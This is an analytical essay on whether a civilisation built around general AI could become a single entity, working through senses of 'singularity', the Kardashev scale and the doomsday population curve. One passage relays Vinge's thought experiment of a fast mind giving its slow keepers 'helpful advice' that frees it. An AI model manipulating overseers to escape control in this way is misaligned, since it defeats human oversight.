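# Could a civilisation built around general AI become a single entity?

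## What the idea claims, and the terms needed to judge it

A technological singularity is a point at which technical change outruns people's ability to predict or control it, usually because machines more intelligent than humans drive the change. The novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the term. A larger idea holds that Earth's civilisation is at such a point now, that the event matters on an interstellar scale, and that a civilisation built around general AI could become a single entity, much as single cells long ago became animals. General AI, which companies and newspapers usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI), means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

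The idea bundles three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- the timing claim, that Earth's civilisation is at a singularity now or will be very soon;
- the scale claim, that the event matters across interstellar distances and not only on Earth;
- the unity claim, that the resulting civilisation is one entity, or could become one.

The claim about timing gets most of the headlines. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast "We're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, is a little more careful and speaks of "standing in the foothills of the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks the talk of a singularity is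 mostly made up, according to Gameblog's *« J'ai attendu ça toute ma vie »* (2026). Altman's remark does not show that OpenAI has general AI, or a system that can improve itself without end, as Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) points out. Several researchers say that current models still depend on objectives, hardware and training methods that humans supply.

### How the claims come apart

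Suppose a dozen companies and states each own AI systems that improve themselves at about the same pace. Change becomes too fast for anyone to control, and nobody can forecast the next year, but the dozen owners remain rivals. The timing claim would then be true and the unity claim false. Altman holds something like this combination of views. Gameblog reports that he wants AI in the hands of the people and does not want a single model to become what he calls a machine God.

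A civilisation could become unified, in one sense, without a singularity. For example, the world's states could merge into a republic with one parliament and one army, and run it on computers no more intelligent than today's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, and in a 2006 paper he counts a democratic world republic as one possible example.

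Scale is just as easy to separate from the rest. People could spread to nearby stars in slow ships over ten thousand years, under governments that never agree. Machines could also remake the Earth within a decade without ever leaving it.

The claims still bear on one another. A fast singularity might help create unity, because whoever got far enough ahead could stop everyone else from catching up. Interstellar scale seems to make unity harder. Bostrom would not count a government of the whole Earth as a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach, and the further a civilisation spreads, the more chances it has to grow such colonies. Someone who holds all three claims therefore has to explain how the civilisation would stay unified as it spread.

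### "Singularity" and "singular"

"The AI singularity" and "a singular AI" mean different things, though their shared root makes them easy to confuse. A singularity is a break in a process, while a singular entity is one thing where there might have been, or used to be, many.

A singularity in the mathematical sense does not require separate things to become one. Take the quantity 1/(10 − t), where t is time in years. It equals 1 after 9 years, 10 after 9.9 years and 100 after 9.99 years, and at exactly 10 years it has no value. Mathematicians call that point a singularity, whether the quantity measures the output of one factory or of ten thousand competing factories. Things can also unify without a singularity, as England and Scotland did in 1707 when they became one kingdom with one parliament.

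A technological singularity is a looser notion than a mathematical one, because technical change could become too fast to predict without ever becoming infinite. Neither notion involves oneness, so evidence that AI progress is speeding up does not show whether civilisation will become a single entity.

### Four meanings of "one entity"

Even the unity claim is vague as it stands, because "one entity" can mean at least four things:

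- One agent, a whole that acts on goals of its own. A firm buys, sues and plans as a unit, though few people would say that it is alive or that it has experiences.
- One organism, a whole through which the parts live and reproduce. In most ant species the workers leave nearly all the breeding to the queen, so natural selection works largely on whole colonies, yet the queen gives no orders.
- One mind, a single stream of thought and experience, such as a person has.
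- One controlling power, an authority that nobody in its territory can defy for long. An empire can be that while its provinces hate it, speak forty languages and want forty different things.

The first of the four depends on what the whole aims at, the organism on how its parts reproduce, the mind on what thoughts and experiences its parts share, and the controlling power on who can overrule whom. A civilisation could meet any one of these criteria without meeting the others.

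People tend to treat these meanings as one because a human being is an agent, an organism and a mind all at once, and has fairly good control of their own limbs. Beren (2026), a blogger who labels the whole discussion wildly speculative, suggests why these traits occur together in humans. A brain can exchange information with the outside only through a very narrow channel, so each brain has had to carry all the core mental skills itself. AI systems start out with fast connections and are easy to copy. If their internal representations turn out similar enough, they might exchange thoughts directly, and a mind could then be a temporary assembly of shared modules, loaded as the job requires. In that case, the human combination of traits would be a poor guide to what an AI civilisation looks like.

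Beren's essay is also the closest thing to a current statement of the unity claim. It describes a "supermind" that relates to lesser AI minds roughly as a body relates to its cells. The lesser minds would be highly specialised, own nothing independently and not set their own objectives. They would be strictly policed from within, because a submind that pursued its own ends would be a kind of cancer. Only the supermind could choose goals, reproduce and survive by itself, which makes it an agent, an organism and a controlling power. Its name suggests that it is also a subject of experience, but the argument is about goals, resources and control, and would be just as strong if the supermind had no experiences.

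Beren's account of how a supermind might arise starts from selection among policies, or rules for acting. If S is how well a policy does under competition and β is the strength of the competition, each policy's share is proportional to e^(βS), so the best policy crowds out the rest as β grows. But evolution has not produced a single super-organism, and Beren thinks this is mainly because success depends on what everybody else is doing. A predator that gets too good at hunting runs short of prey, and the surviving prey evolve better defences. To get a single winner, Beren has to assume that more intelligence beats less whatever the others do, which he admits is a very strong condition. Intelligence may use more resources than it gains. Success also depends on position, since somebody cleverer than the American president can issue the same orders and nobody will carry them out. These doubts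 seem serious enough that the supermind is best treated as a conditional possibility.

Other visions of an AI future fit the list only in part. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagines a "global brain" made of many powerful general AI systems, each with its own interests and an urge to cooperate. Whether this would be one mind or many connected minds depends on how much the systems share. It clearly need not be one controlling power.

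### Agents and superintelligence

An agent is a system that has goals and a picture of the world, and acts on them. Beren uses a broader definition, which requires no picture of the world and counts any policy that maps states to actions as an agent. This definition is adequate for a model of selection, but useless as a test of unity, because a thermostat satisfies it and almost any civilisation would too.

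A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. It is much stronger than general AI, and achieving general AI would not automatically bring about superintelligence or a singularity, let alone a supermind. Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, place general AI and superintelligence on a continuum of machine intelligence that ends in a theoretical ideal they call Universal AI. Their report covers the stretch between human-level AI and superintelligence.

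### Distance and power

A light-year is the distance light travels in a year, about 9.5 trillion kilometres. The nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light-years away, and the Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across. No signal can travel faster than light, so anyone who sent a question to the nearest star would wait more than eight years for an answer.

Writers usually measure the size of civilisations on the Kardashev scale, which sorts them by the power they use. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964 to work out what sort of civilisation could send signals between stars. His Type I was the Earth of his own day, according to Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014), which criticises later writers for treating his work too freely. The astronomer Carl Sagan later moved Type I up to a planetary level and spaced the types evenly.

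| Type | Kardashev's power (watts) | Sagan's version (watts) | Roughly equal to, in Sagan's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4 × 10¹² | 10¹⁶ | Sunlight falling on the Earth |
| II | 4 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | Output of a star like the Sun |
| III | 4 × 10³⁷ | 10³⁶ | Output of a galaxy |

A formula gives values between the types: K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is power in watts. Humanity used about 1.7 × 10¹³ watts in 2015. The logarithm of that is 13.23, so K is 0.72. *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (Gray, 2021) gives the same figure, and 0.58 for the year 1800. Each tenth of a point means ten times the power, so Earth is still short of Type I by a factor of about 600.

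If power use grows by one per cent a year, Gray calculates that reaching Type I would take about 600 years and Type II about 3,000. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, extends the trend since 1975 and puts Type I around the year 2500. Reaching it by 2100 would require power use to grow by nearly eight per cent a year from its 2015 level, but the actual rate in the decade to 2016 was 1.7 per cent. A singularity might bring growth that fast, but then the forecast of Type I by 2100 would depend on the timing claim and couldn't also be used to support it.

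The Kardashev scale is easily misread in two ways. First, Earth's place on it depends on whose definition is used. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) calls present-day humanity roughly Type I, which is fair by Kardashev's definition but wrong by Sagan's, so a claim that Earth is "nearly Type I" is unclear unless it specifies the definition. Second, the scale measures power, but people often treat it as a measure of reach, as the same work notes. A Type II civilisation could stay around its own star for ever, while probes scattered thinly across fifty stars might use less power than France. The scale also doesn't count entities. Ten thousand hostile civilisations that together used the light of a galaxy would use the same total power as one united civilisation that did so.

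### Who holds the combined idea

No published work seems to argue for all three claims together. The claims come from different authors, and the closest works combine only some of them.

*Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations* grew out of a question about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence and considers the singularity on an interstellar scale. It suggests that civilisations that have come through a singularity may be unusually eager to communicate, which could create a "galactic cultural field". It treats them both as possible partners in conversation and as humanity's own possible future. Since conversation needs at least two parties, this would be a community of civilisations, still some way short of a single entity.

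Elon Musk's imagery comes closest to the idea. When his rocket company SpaceX took over his AI company xAI in February 2026, he described the mission in a memo as "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe" (Fortune, 2026). In the same memo, quoted by the trade site Telecompetitor, he called a million orbiting data centres a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". Musk sees a path to launching one terawatt of capacity a year from Earth. At that steady rate, reaching Type II would take a hundred trillion years, so it would depend almost entirely on much faster growth later. The article *xAI Blasts Off* describes "sentient sun" as presumably a fanciful name for very advanced AI, which is probably right. Musk also said in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived. His public remarks therefore include all the parts of the idea, but he has apparently never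 argued that one of them leads to the others.

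## Finding out which singularity is meant

Before anyone can check whether Earth's civilisation is at a singularity, they have to know what the person making the claim means by the word. It helps to ask what would have to happen for the claim to be true, and whether people could still make forecasts afterwards. Authors since the 1950s have answered both questions quite differently, and evidence for one kind of singularity is often not evidence for another.

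### A break in human affairs

The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first person to speak of a singularity in technical progress, but his remark survives only in a paraphrase by his friend Ulam. In an obituary for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

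Ulam's passage doesn't mention thinking machines. Just before it, he quotes von Neumann's fear that people might lose interest in science and turn to quite different things. Von Neumann may have been thinking of changes in human concerns at least as much as changes in machines. The exact wording is also weak evidence of what he meant, since Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the first draft in haste.

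Later authors have still relied on the paraphrase. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) prints it as von Neumann's own words, leaves out the part about how people live, and takes it to mean that progress is exponential, multiplying by a constant factor in each period. "Ever accelerating" doesn't imply exponential growth. A dropped stone falls faster and faster, but its speed rises by the same amount each second.

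### An explosion of intelligence

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described the mechanism that most later authors rely on. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Kurzweil leaves out this condition when he quotes Good's sentence.

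Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He had little evidence for his forecast. He guessed, without giving a calculation, that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably make it ultraintelligent for double the cost. Someone had estimated the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100 billion or more, and Good thought it might not be extravagant to value the machine at a million times that, though he was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative.

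Good's argument has a gap because he compares the machine with any single person, but thousands of specialists design today's chips, using tools that took decades to build. A machine cleverer than each of them could still design chips more slowly than all of them together, at least until its owners could afford to run many copies.

"Designing better machines" can also mean several things. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion in which AI improves only AI software, one in which it also improves chip technology, and one in which it takes over chip production too. The software feedback loop has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a factory. If better software were not enough to keep progress accelerating, better chips might still do it. Anyone who announces that the intelligence explosion has begun should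 therefore be able to say which of these loops is running without people.

### A barrier to prediction

For Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, what matters most is what people could know after the runaway that Good described. He lists four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about:

- computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people;
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a superhumanly intelligent entity;
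- links between people and computers so intimate that the users reasonably count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

All the routes except the biological one depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge concluded from the steady progress of hardware that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He knew that AI enthusiasts were always saying "thirty years", so he gave dates and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. That window has about four years left. He also expected improving people to be much easier than building AI from scratch, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans, but so far building AI has proved easier.

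Vinge's argument that forecasting would fail starts from animals, which can adapt to problems but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would be as far from us as we are from the lower animals, and at that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". A rabbit couldn't forecast a stock market crash even if the crash happened slowly. In a later talk, reported by Centauri Dreams, Vinge said that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm.

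Superhuman intelligence is essential to Vinge's singularity. Without it, he thought, there would be only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He suspected that von Neumann had been thinking of ordinary progress.

Vinge also distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind. Weak superhumanity is a mind like ours that runs much faster. He asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Two weeks of the masters' time would give the prisoner about 38,000 years to come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Strong superhumanity is a better kind of mind. Vinge doubts that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog.

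The barrier to prediction applies mainly to strong superhumanity. People have some idea of what a very fast person would want and could plan around it, even if the plans went badly. They have much less idea of what a strongly superhuman mind would find interesting. Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence mistakenly assumed the weak kind.

Vinge described what the world should look like if he was wrong. In the early 2000s, hardware performance would begin to level off because nobody could automate the complicated design work needed to keep improving it. The machines would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up". Processor clock speeds did stop rising much around 2005, but chipmakers kept total computing power growing by running more processors in parallel, so the evidence for this scenario is weak.

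### A very steep curve

Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. His definition requires no particular invention. His main reason for expecting such a period is what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolution speeds up because each stage uses the results of the one before. Biological evolution produced brains, brains produced technology, and technology now helps produce better technology.

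Kurzweil claims that, under this law, the pace of technical innovation doubles every decade and the power of information technology doubles about every year. He says the growth rate also rises, because cheaper computing attracts more money for research. He supports this with fifteen lists of milestones, running from the origin of life to recent inventions, in which the gaps between events shrink steadily towards the present. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because people remember recent events in far more detail than old ones. A list of milestones would probably thin out towards the past even if nothing had accelerated.

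Kurzweil expects people to keep up by merging with their machines. Tiny robots in the brain's capillaries would extend human thinking, and the artificial part of each person's intelligence would at least double in power every year while the biological part stayed the same. Before long, nearly all thinking would be artificial. Kurzweil would still call the result human, because he sees humans as the species that tries to go beyond its limits.

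Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both dates. Vinge expected minds beyond the human level shortly after the first human-level machine, so for him general AI in 2029 would mean a singularity almost at once, whereas for Kurzweil it would be a milestone sixteen years before the singularity.

### Why a smooth curve is no barrier

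An exponential curve is about the easiest kind of growth to forecast. Anyone who knows the starting value and the doubling time can work out the value at any date, and there is no date at which the calculation stops working. Kurzweil does this sort of sum himself. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, he says, the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He seems to credit each decade with the rate at its end, which gives

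10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

Smooth doubling gives (10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800 years. The two methods differ by more than a quarter, but a forecast made a century ahead would be extraordinarily good if it came within a third of the right answer.

An exponential curve has no special point where it takes off. Kurzweil writes that we are reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes noticeable and soon explosive, but where the knee appears depends on where the graph ends. If something doubles every year, the line reaches an eighth of its final height three years before the right-hand edge and shoots up from there. This is true whether the graph ends in 2030 or 2130, so every generation that draws it up to its own near future will find itself at the knee.

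Kurzweil acknowledges that the growth rates stay finite, that mathematically there is "no discontinuity", and that the break will exist only from the standpoint of people who have not enhanced themselves. He compares it to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns, but finds it difficult "although not impossible" to look beyond it. Vinge's barrier would be much harder to see past. It arises when machines more intelligent than people do the thinking, and it could appear while every growth curve stayed smooth. Computing power might double as forecast through the year in which machines overtake people, while every forecast of what the machines did with it turned out wrong.

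Vinge contributes to the confusion by describing the event as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He also uses a hardware trend to date it. This is not inconsistent, since a trend can show when we will reach a barrier without showing what lies beyond it.

### Which senses conflict

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that people were mashing three different ideas into "Singularity paste". He sorted them into schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one:

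- Accelerating Change, which he associates with Kurzweil. The core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive.
- Event Horizon, which he associates with Vinge. The core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything at all about it.
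- Intelligence Explosion, which he associates with Good and himself. The core claim is that smarter minds can make themselves smarter still. The strong claim is that each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, so that the process surges to superintelligence before it reaches physical limits.

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like. Making such a prediction at all contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim. Assuming that Moore's law will still hold also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because once the designers are faster than humans, there's no reason for progress to continue at the old pace.

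The strong Event Horizon claim seems too strong. The argument for it is that you could only know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move if you played chess as well as it did. But someone who can't predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it would beat them. People might also be able to predict something about the outcome of a superintelligence's actions, especially if they knew its goals, even if they couldn't predict the steps.

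The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considers a stricter sense of the word, a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. If computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the new computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers doesn't expect this to happen, because physics sets limits. He uses the word "singularity" for Good's intelligence explosion instead.

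| Sense | What has to happen | Would fast, smooth progress be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Break in human affairs | Life as people know it cannot go on | Perhaps, if it disrupts enough |
| Intelligence explosion | Machines design better machines, which do the same in turn | No |
| Barrier to prediction | A mind appears that human models cannot cover | No |
| Very steep curve | Technical change transforms human life irreversibly | Yes, if it is fast and deep enough |
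| Infinite growth | Speed and intelligence pass every finite level by a definite date | No |

In his July 2026 announcement, Altman described the singularity as part of a single exponential with no decisive tipping point, so in the table's terms his claim is about a steep curve. Rapid progress in AI would be good evidence for that claim, but it would not show that nobody can forecast what comes next.

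The test can mislead when a speaker switches from one sense of "singularity" to another partway through. A talk might open with a chart of falling computing costs and conclude that nobody can know what lies ahead. The chart supports only a steep curve, so the listener has to ask why a steep curve would create a barrier to prediction.

### The argument that superintelligence will follow

Chalmers rebuilt Good's reasoning so that critics could see exactly what they would have to deny. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. (The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a piece for IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technology, complained that Chalmers refused to define these terms in a talk. The paper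 does define them.) The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers calls the premises equivalence, extension and amplification. Each holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using the abilities they have, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. He does not define a defeater as whatever prevents a singularity, because that would make the argument almost empty.

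Chalmers supports the equivalence premise with brain emulation, which means simulating the processes inside a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. John Searle objected that an emulation might behave correctly and still have no mind. Chalmers answers that only behaviour matters for this argument, because systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had minds. Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus denied that computation could reproduce human thought at all. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a classical computer, and that engineers could exploit whatever physical process the brain uses. The main remaining objection is that the brain is not a mechanical system, which few biologists would accept.

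These objections are somewhat weaker now. AI has advanced mostly by training neural networks, without anyone emulating a human brain. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

The extension premise is more doubtful, because the method that produces AI may not be what Chalmers calls an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Brain emulation is a poor candidate, since a more accurate copy of Einstein's brain would still be only as intelligent as Einstein. Running the copy faster would not count, because Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate things. So emulation, which he uses to argue for the equivalence premise, does little to support the extension premise. A system that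 learns from human work could also stall near human level, although chess programs went far beyond it.

The usual argument for the amplification premise is that if people can build something more intelligent than themselves, then it can do the same, and so can each of its successors. But the gains could shrink. Suppose the first AI+ scores 100 on some scale and designs a successor that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, then 117.5, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine in the series builds a better machine, as Good said, but none of them ever reaches 120. To cross a gap like the one between mouse and human, the gains must not shrink too quickly. Whether they do depends on how much progress further research yields, which we can't learn from the definition of intelligence.

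The example also assumes a single scale of intelligence, as does the argument, which Chalmers admits. Real systems have uneven abilities, and one that outdoes every mathematician may still be bad at running a warehouse. I think the argument still works if the abilities that matter for AI research improve together, but somebody has to show that they do.

In a 2017 survey, 29 per cent of the machine-learning researchers asked thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, and half thought this unlikely or quite unlikely. Opinion may well have shifted since, given how much the systems have changed.

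Even if every premise is true, the conclusion does not show that the singularity is happening now, because Chalmers lets "before long" mean within centuries and "soon after" mean within decades. Superintelligence in the year 2250 would fit his conclusion. He also leaves open how history would go afterwards. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), by contrast, includes in the singularity hypothesis a fundamental discontinuity in human history, after which our fate depends largely on how we deal with artificial agents.

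### What the authors say about unity

None of these authors argues that a singularity would turn civilisation into one entity, and most hardly discuss it. Von Neumann, in Ulam's paraphrase, spoke of the history of the human race, a phrase that covers everybody at once. Chalmers uses "AI" as a mass term, like "water", so "there will be AI++" would be true of one superintelligence or of a million. He lists "an arms race of warring machines" among the dangers, so he can't have thought unity was guaranteed.

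Good writes about "the machine" in the singular, but he means the first of a series. He expected it to contain a vast number of artificial neurons, perhaps connected by tiny radio transmitters with a range much shorter than the machine itself. It would be a single entity on the scale of a brain or a building. Until it was built, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines working in very close partnership, but still as separate entities.

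It's easy to read more unity into Kurzweil than he claims. He describes a merger of human and machine thinking, which could happen in each of eight billion people without joining them to each other. He does say that a million machines could "become one" and then separate again, and even do both at the same time. In a dialogue he invents, a machine from 2048 says of human and machine knowledge, "We like to think of it as one civilization". But a civilisation can be one in that sense and still contain many people who disagree, as France does. He also expects "our" intelligence to spread through the universe, but doesn't explain what would keep it ours, or single, once it had spread.

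Vinge comes closest to the unity claim. On his network route, computers and their users wake up as an entity, and he says that even a version that included all mankind could look like a nightmare. Yet he also thinks a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably be a "Society of Mind", the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's term for a mind made of many simpler agents. Some of the parts might be as intelligent as a human being and do nothing but process signals. The two ideas are compatible if one entity can be made of many minds, but then it is hard to count the entities.

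Towards the end of the essay, Vinge makes the question harder still. Strongly superhuman minds would communicate at widely varying rates, some far faster than speech or writing. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on. A civilisation of such minds might be one entity while it designed a power station and many entities the next morning, so whether it was a single entity would depend on when you asked.

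He does hint at a test, which is to tell self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. This test works well enough for familiar cases. The two halves of a brain exchange far more information than two people in conversation, and most of us would count the halves as one mind and the people as two. But bandwidth alone can't be enough, because the computers of rival trading firms exchange enormous amounts of data through a stock exchange every second while each firm tries to profit at the others' expense.

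In his later talk, according to Centauri Dreams, Vinge also described how people might settle the stars if no singularity came. The settlements could easily keep in touch by radio, and over time there could be thousands of distinct human histories, with people sharing their experience across the centuries. He doesn't say that a singularity would instead bring one history and one entity, and by his own account he could hardly know. If human models fail at the singularity, they fail for predictions of unity too, so anyone confident that a single entity lies beyond it no longer treats it as a barrier to prediction.

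## Checking whether growth is reaching a singularity now

A barrier to prediction would be hard to see from this side of it, but growth leaves figures that people can check. The usual equation for growth that feeds on itself is

dx/dt = k·x^p

where x is whatever is growing, t is time, k sets the pace, and p sets how strongly growth depends on the level already reached. Dividing by x gives the percentage growth rate, k·x^(p−1). If p is 1, that rate never changes and growth is exponential. If p is below 1, the rate falls as x grows. If p is above 1, the rate keeps rising, and x becomes infinite at a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

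Suppose x starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, so that growth starts at 10 per cent a year whatever p is.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

With p = 2, the first doubling takes 5 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's example of computers that design their successors. With p = 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years.

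Halfway to the singularity, the p = 2 column is only about 20 per cent above the exponential one, and rough data could easily hide a difference of that size. The date of the singularity is also very sensitive to p. When x starts at 1, the singularity comes after 1/(k(p − 1)) years, which is 100 years if p is 1.1 and 1,000 years if p is 1.01. So showing that p is above 1 does not show that a singularity is near.

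No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop holding before the date it gives. The useful test is whether the percentage growth rate keeps rising as x rises.

### A population formula that ran out in 2026

The best-known use of the equation concerns the number of people on Earth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and fitted them with

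N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This is a solution of the growth equation with p = 1 + 1/0.99, or about 2.01. It makes the population infinite late in 2026, and the paper's full title names the day as Friday, 13 November.

The authors had reason to expect p to be above 1 because, although crowding slows the growth of most species, people can communicate and form coalitions. A larger coalition might be better at overcoming hazards and raising living standards, until the whole population could be treated as a single player in a game against nature. This idea resembles the unity claim. The curve is poor evidence for that claim, because rival nations that copied one another's crops and medicines could produce the same curve.

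The constants do give the advertised date. The figure 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and two decimal places cover about four days, one of which was Friday the 13th. But the authors put the margin of error at 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was a joke. It also means that the passing of the date doesn't refute the formula, because the margin runs until 2032. The population figures do refute it:

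| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14.4% |

The formula's figure for 1960 is about 7 per cent too low, which matches its typical error on the older data, but its figure for 2020 is more than three times the actual value.

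The growth rate showed the departure from the formula about two decades before the total population did. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the late 1960s and had dropped below the formula's rate by the mid-1970s. The population was by then larger than the formula predicted, so the total did not fall behind until about the mid-1990s. A 1987 paper by Umpleby was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts the population ahead even in 1994, halfway to doomsday, although the constants above make the two about level that year.

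The main cause was a fall in birth rates, as the fact-checkers at Faktoje (2024) point out. The formula assumed that better living conditions would keep widening the gap between births and deaths. This happened for a while, because fewer children died, but then parents had fewer children. *End of the world in 2026?* says the cause was that the model put no limit on resources. That seems less convincing, since families shrank most in countries with plenty of food. Von Foerster and colleagues had recommended cutting the average family to just above two children, roughly the current world average. According to Time, von Foerster didn't really believe that the population would become infinite.

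The fit was also looser than its margin of error suggests. *End of the world in 2026?* notes that a doomsday around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also fits the data reasonably well. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko refitted the curve with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He finds exponential growth at first and growth of von Foerster's kind only from around 1700, with an extrapolated singularity in 2030. The real population diverged from that curve decades ago, so a law that seemed to cover two thousand years may have held for less than three hundred.

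Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used their formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But actual growth fell below the formula's rate about fifteen years after they published it.

### Turning points that crowd together

Alexander Panov applies similar mathematics to the whole history of life. In *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations*, he lists 19 turning points, each of which resolved a crisis. They run from the origin of life, about four billion years ago, through the Cambrian explosion and the beginning of farming to the information revolution, which he dates to 1950. The gaps between them shrink by a roughly constant factor. Gaps that shrink this way add up to a finite time, so the turning points converge on a date, which Panov puts at 2004, give or take 15 years.

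His turning points run from four billion years before 2004 to 54 years before it in 18 steps, which implies that each gap is about 2.7 times shorter than the one before. The next turning points would have come in about 1984, 1997, 2001 and 2003, with infinitely many more before the end of 2004. In this pattern, the number of turning points per year follows the growth equation with p = 2.

Panov calls the singularity a "mathematical artifact". He concludes only that a pattern that held for four billion years has to change in roughly the first half of this century. This is sensible, but a slowdown would fit it as well as a takeoff. The latest date in his margin for the singularity, 2019, has passed, so either the pattern has already changed or the turning points since 1950 are hard to recognise.

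The similarity between Panov's date and those of von Foerster and Vinge is weaker evidence than he takes it to be. World population had already stopped following von Foerster's curve when Panov wrote, Vinge based his date on a hardware trend, and a date can easily fall within a fifty-year window.

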